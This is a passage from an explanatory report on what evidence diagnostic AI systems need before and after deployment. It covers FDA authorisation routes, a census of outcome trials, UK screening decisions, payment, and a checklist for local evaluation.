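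This bias inflates the 81% figure and makes the share of trials without a benefit look too small. Its size is unknown, but researchers could estimate it by following up every trial in the public registers, including unpublished ones.

#### Reviews from 2026

Newer reviews have the same difficulty. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) classifies the results of 54 randomised trials as positive, neutral, mixed or negative. One positive trial involved 168 adults with diabetes and depression, whose daily step count rose by 19% when AI chose their text messages. More walking may well be good for them, but counting trials this way gives that result the same weight as a fall in deaths.

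Evidence about patient outcomes remains scarce. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) found only one randomised trial whose primary result was a reduction in deaths, the Taiwanese ECG trial. In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (2026), eight of the 11 studies reported effects on clinicians and five reported effects on patients.

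## What must be shown before a diagnostic AI is deployed, and is it enough?

A company can sell a diagnostic AI system in the United States without showing that it improves anyone's health. The company usually has to show only that the system is as safe and effective as a similar product already on sale. A 2026 census linked three of 1,357 authorised AI devices to a study of patient outcomes. The census missed some trials, but the proportion would probably still be very small if they were included. The UK bodies that oversee screening ask for more evidence, and by the end of 2026 neither eye nor breast screening in England used AI routinely. Such caution may protect patients or harm them, depending on the care they get in the meantime.

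### Three routes to the US market

The FDA offers medical device makers three main routes to market. The last column shows how 691 AI devices authorised up to July 2023 were divided among them.

| Route | Devices it is for | What the maker has to show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those similar to a device already on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to that device | 668 (96.7%) |
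| De Novo | New types with low to moderate risk | That the device itself is safe and effective for its purpose | 20 (2.9%) |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness | 3 (0.4%) |

In a 510(k) application, the maker names an older device, called the predicate. The new device must have the same purpose, and any technical differences must not make it less safe or effective. Makers can often show this with laboratory tests or stored images, without a new trial in patients. About a third of the AI devices that took this route trace back to devices that contained no AI.

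Small losses can build up along a chain of predicate devices. Suppose each new device is two percentage points less sensitive than the last, a gap too small for its maker's study to detect. After five steps, sensitivity has fallen by ten points, although every device passed the comparison with its predicate.

IDx-DR had no predicate, so it took the De Novo route in 2018, supported by the 900-patient trial described earlier. Its authorisation created a new device type, and later retinopathy systems could cite IDx-DR as their predicate. The FDA's rules for that type require clinical accuracy data, so a company cannot rely on resemblance alone. The rules do not require evidence of the device's effect on patients' eyesight.

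Systems that converse with patients or doctors raise a further problem because they can give an unlimited range of answers. In August, the FDA was considering whether to require some of them to demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). A model could pass such a test and still not help its users. In the Oxford experiment, LLMs did well alone, but the people who consulted them did not.

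Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for how these devices perform. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. That is true of the model itself, but developers cannot easily see how staff at a particular hospital use its advice.

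### How many devices have evidence on patient outcomes?

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
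| Results published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Main outcome was a patient outcome, such as death or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured accuracy or another surrogate outcome. Companies sponsored 32 of them, and only nine reported results for any subgroup of patients. The paper describes all 34 as prospective, meaning researchers planned them before collecting the data, but its table lists four as retrospective.

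The search could easily have missed trials. The researchers took trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) pages, which would not list a trial that began after clearance. They also ran an automatic search for papers containing a device's name and words such as "mortality", which would miss papers that did not use the product's commercial name. The European review of colonoscopy software described earlier combined 44 randomised trials, more than the census found for all AI devices. Some of those trials may have tested products not sold in the US, and none measured cancer or deaths, so they would not add to the three.

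Many of the devices also do not need a trial that measures illness or death, because they only take measurements from scans or improve the scans themselves. Radiology accounts for 78% of all the devices. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, found that the most common use was quantitative image analysis, which includes tasks such as measuring the size of a heart. Other products make scans clearer or quicker.

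Suppose, as a rough test of these objections, that nine in ten devices need no outcome trial. That leaves 136 devices, and the three with outcome studies are 2% of them. If the census also missed nine of every ten outcome studies, the true number would be 30, or 22%. Nearly four in five of the relevant devices would still have no evidence on patient outcomes.

Earlier counts, using other methods, also found little evidence. In the FDA's summaries for the 691 devices in the first table, researchers found data from randomised trials for six devices and patient outcomes for three, even counting vital signs as an outcome. Nearly half the summaries omitted the study design. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a count of 521 devices, of which 22 had been through a randomised trial and 226 had no published clinical validation.

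A device without public evidence may still work well. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that companies may hold unpublished studies, and they did not compare AI with other devices, so public evidence may be just as scarce for ordinary equipment. But a hospital cannot use unpublished studies to choose between products, and the number of products keeps growing. The FDA authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, according to *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, and Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, put the total at more than 1,600 by September 2026.

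### Europe and the UK

In the European Union, a product needs a CE mark. For most diagnostic software, an independent organisation called a notified body first checks the maker's evidence that the product is safe and performs as claimed. Accuracy studies can be enough evidence. The maker must keep collecting data after launch and issue safety notices when it corrects a fault. The EU's AI Act adds duties that are taking effect in stages.

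Great Britain still accepts the CE mark as permission to sell a product, but adding that product to a national screening programme requires a separate decision. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *Diabetic retinopathy*, the committee considers changing a programme when there is strong evidence that this could improve outcomes.

The committee has also supported a change that mainly saved time, by freeing appointments. In 2016 it recommended screening people at low risk of sight loss every two years instead of every year, after a large study found this safe. Software that neither improves nor harms patients' sight but saves graders time could be recommended on the same grounds.

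The UK National Screening Committee's consultation on automated grading closed on 3 August 2026, and the committee does not appear to have announced a new recommendation since. Its reviewers supported an in-service evaluation, a test inside the working programme, and their review describes two ways to run one. The software could replace the first human grader and send the photographs it flags straight to the second. Or it could screen photographs before the first grader sees them, which saves less time but keeps all the human checks for anyone it flags. In both cases, people would check only a sample of the photographs it clears.

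Scotland's long-standing software, iGradingM, illustrates why a programme should keep testing a system it already uses. The same review lists its sensitivity for any retinopathy as lower than human graders'. This may do little harm, because "any retinopathy" includes mild changes that need only another photograph at the next screening.

EDITH, a trial of AI-assisted breast cancer screening in England, launched on 23 November 2026 and will include nearly 700,000 women over three years at a cost of £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It began in Cambridgeshire and will expand to 30 sites. At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram, and the NHS will change its practice only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current method, according to 张's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026), an article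 from the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

Sweden's MASAI trial had already tested this kind of reading, but there is good reason to repeat the trial in England. England usually invites women every three years, so a cancer missed at one screen has longer to grow before the next than it would in Sweden.

As with the colonoscopy software described earlier, NICE's draft guidance on prostate scans would let hospitals use five AI tools while researchers gather evidence, in this case for two years. Yesil (2026), in *UK NHS Pauses Full Prostate AI Rollout*, notes that the tools would serve only as a second reader.

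### How payment affects use

A clinic allowed to use a system still needs somebody to pay for it. In 2021 the American Medical Association, which maintains the billing codes that US doctors use, introduced code 92229 for a retinal exam that software reads without a doctor. Medicare set a national price of about $45 for the exam the following year.

A fee for each exam favours busy clinics. Suppose the camera, software and staff time cost a clinic $12,000 a year. At $45 an exam, it would need about 267 exams a year to break even. A large city practice could do that many, but a rural clinic with 100 diabetic patients could not.

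Early billing data fit this pattern. Wu and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2023) searched 11 billion US insurance claims filed between 2018 and mid-2023. Only two uses of AI, assessing heart disease and detecting diabetic retinopathy, had passed 10,000 claims. More than 30 million Americans have diabetes, so very few of them can have had an AI eye exam by then. Use of medical AI was concentrated in richer urban areas with teaching hospitals. These figures are more than three years old and leave out exams that clinics did not bill for.

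Payment can also spread a product that does not help, as Medicare's higher fee for computer-aided detection in mammography did. Abulibdeh and colleagues want insurers to tie payment to proven clinical benefit. A strict rule could stop a useful system from reaching enough clinics for anyone to measure its benefit, so insurers could instead pay for a limited time while researchers collect evidence.

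### How much evidence should come first?

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of evidence. Before clearance, a maker would test its software on stored data from varied groups of patients. Around the time of clearance, it would run a study of at least 500 patients in working clinics, measuring safety and ease of use. After clearance, it would run a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients, measuring outcomes such as death, illness or quality of life.

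This order makes sense, but the numbers are too small for many uses. The paper's justification for 500 is that most existing trials are smaller, which does not show that 500 is enough. If 5% of patients have the disease, a study of 500 includes 25 patients with it. If the software flags 23 of those 25, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 75% and 98%.

The outcome trial has the same weakness. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial with 2,000 patients in two equal groups could reliably detect a fall in a common outcome from 20% to about 15%, but a 2% outcome would have to fall to about 0.6%. By the earlier estimate, a trial of sight loss would need about 7,000 people in each group even if all of them had serious retinopathy. A fixed minimum sample size could therefore produce many inconclusive trials.

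Opponents of strict requirements mainly argue that delay harms people who have no specialist, that software changes faster than trials can finish, and that monitoring after launch can replace some trials. The strength of each argument depends on whether the AI is meant for a clinic with no eye specialist or a programme that already works.

#### The cost of waiting

Suppose a region has no retinopathy screening, and 1,000 of its 10,000 diabetic residents have referable disease. At the rates assumed earlier for sensitivity, attendance and treatment, screening everyone once would save the sight of about 18 people. If screening were delayed two years for a trial, some of them would lose their sight, although others could still benefit from later treatment. If no treatment is within reach, the delay would cause no additional sight loss.

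LSHTM found in the Tanzanian trial that AI support almost doubled attendance at follow-up appointments, which strengthens the case for starting early where treatment exists. People in rich countries can lack access to care too. Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*, reports a talk by Grayson Armstrong, a Boston ophthalmologist, on using AI to reduce unequal access to eye care. He said that people would expect a city like Boston to have enough doctors and technology to solve the problem.

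In England, waiting to deploy a diagnostic AI burdens graders more than patients. The number of UK adults with diabetes should rise by about 9%, from 4.5 million in 2024 to 4.9 million by 2050, so the graders' workload is growing slowly enough to allow time for a careful test.

Even urgent need does not justify skipping an accuracy check. Faulty software could send healthy people on long journeys or falsely reassure people who are losing their sight. Checking accuracy on stored photographs also takes far less time than an outcome trial.

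#### Updates to the software

A trial of a care pathway goes out of date more slowly than a test of accuracy. A new version of the software can change which patients it flags, but it would probably not have changed how patients in the Rwandan trial responded to an immediate result.

A screening programme that is already running can check this with little extra work on photographs that experts have already graded, as researchers did when they compared eight systems in London. In Digital Health's *The case for scaling AI in screening for disease*, the leader of that research argues for using AI more widely and for learning how it behaves in working services. A clinic with no specialist has no collection of graded photographs, but it could have a remote grader read several hundred of its own or borrow a collection from a similar clinic with the same camera.

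The FDA also lets makers submit a Predetermined Change Control Plan that describes future updates. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. The plan's value depends on the tests it requires before each release.

#### Monitoring after launch

Monitoring can reveal a broken camera or a sudden rise in flags, but it cannot show whether patients do better with AI than without it unless some comparable patients are assessed without it. It also cannot reveal disease the software missed unless somebody checks the photographs the software cleared.

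Public fault reports do not reliably warn of problems with AI medical devices. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 903 devices to US adverse-event reports and to safety notices from 18 European countries. Makers had recalled 43 of the devices, and 22 of those had no matching report or notice. Doctors are less likely to report missed cases than software crashes because missed cases can go unnoticed.

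The same study suggests that testing before launch might prevent some problems. Makers recalled 2.6% of devices that had a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. Much of that gap may reflect differences in the kind of product. After adjusting for other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported problems had a 3.7% chance of recall in its first year if it had such a study and a 4.9% chance if it did not. Both estimates were very uncertain. Recalls also provide little evidence about benefit, since a device can work as designed without helping anyone.

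Monitoring works best where a programme already has graders, but even there the usual checks may cover too few cases to detect a decline in accuracy. Suppose software clears 10,000 people a year and misses serious disease in 20 of them. Rechecking a random 10% would find about two of these cases. If an update doubled the misses, the same check would find about four, but it would find four or more by chance in about one year in seven without any update. Rechecking half would find about 10 cases before the update and 20 after it, an increase that would hardly ever happen by chance.

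A clinic with no specialist has the strongest reason to start early but is the least able to monitor itself. It should start with an accuracy check and a remote grader, preferably as part of a rollout that reaches clinics in random order. A programme that already works can keep all its human graders until an in-service evaluation shows that it needs fewer.

### What a health service should establish locally

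National authorisation cannot show how a product will perform in a particular hospital. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system. In an outside evaluation, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. A hospital could have discovered this by comparing the alerts with its own records before acting on them.

The following list uses eye screening as the example and draws partly on the UK reviewers' plan for an in-service evaluation. Before launch, a service should:

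- write down what the software is meant to improve, and measure how the existing service performs on it
- run the exact version and cut-off it plans to use on recent local photographs, including unreadable ones, and have experts grade all the flagged photographs and a random sample of the cleared ones
- compare the errors by severity of disease, age, sex, ethnicity, clinic and camera
- estimate how many extra people the software will refer, and confirm that eye clinics can see and treat them
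- decide what happens to a patient whose photograph the software cannot read
- test the whole process with the staff who will use it, including the internet connection and the link to patients' records
- agree with the maker who is liable for errors and how much notice it will give of updates
- decide which results would lead the service to stop using the software, and who has the authority to stop it.

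After launch, it should:

- have people recheck a large random sample of cleared photographs at first, and reduce the sample only when the results justify it
- track the share of photographs flagged or unreadable at each site, and investigate sudden changes
- review disagreements between the software and human graders, and check whether graders find more disease simply because they know about a flag
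- count how many flagged people attend, how many start treatment and how long each step takes, and contact those who do not come
- repeat the test on stored photographs before accepting an update or changing a camera
- compare costs and staff time with the figures from before launch, including the time spent on false alarms
- report faults and serious missed cases to the maker and the regulator, and publish the results even if they are disappointing.
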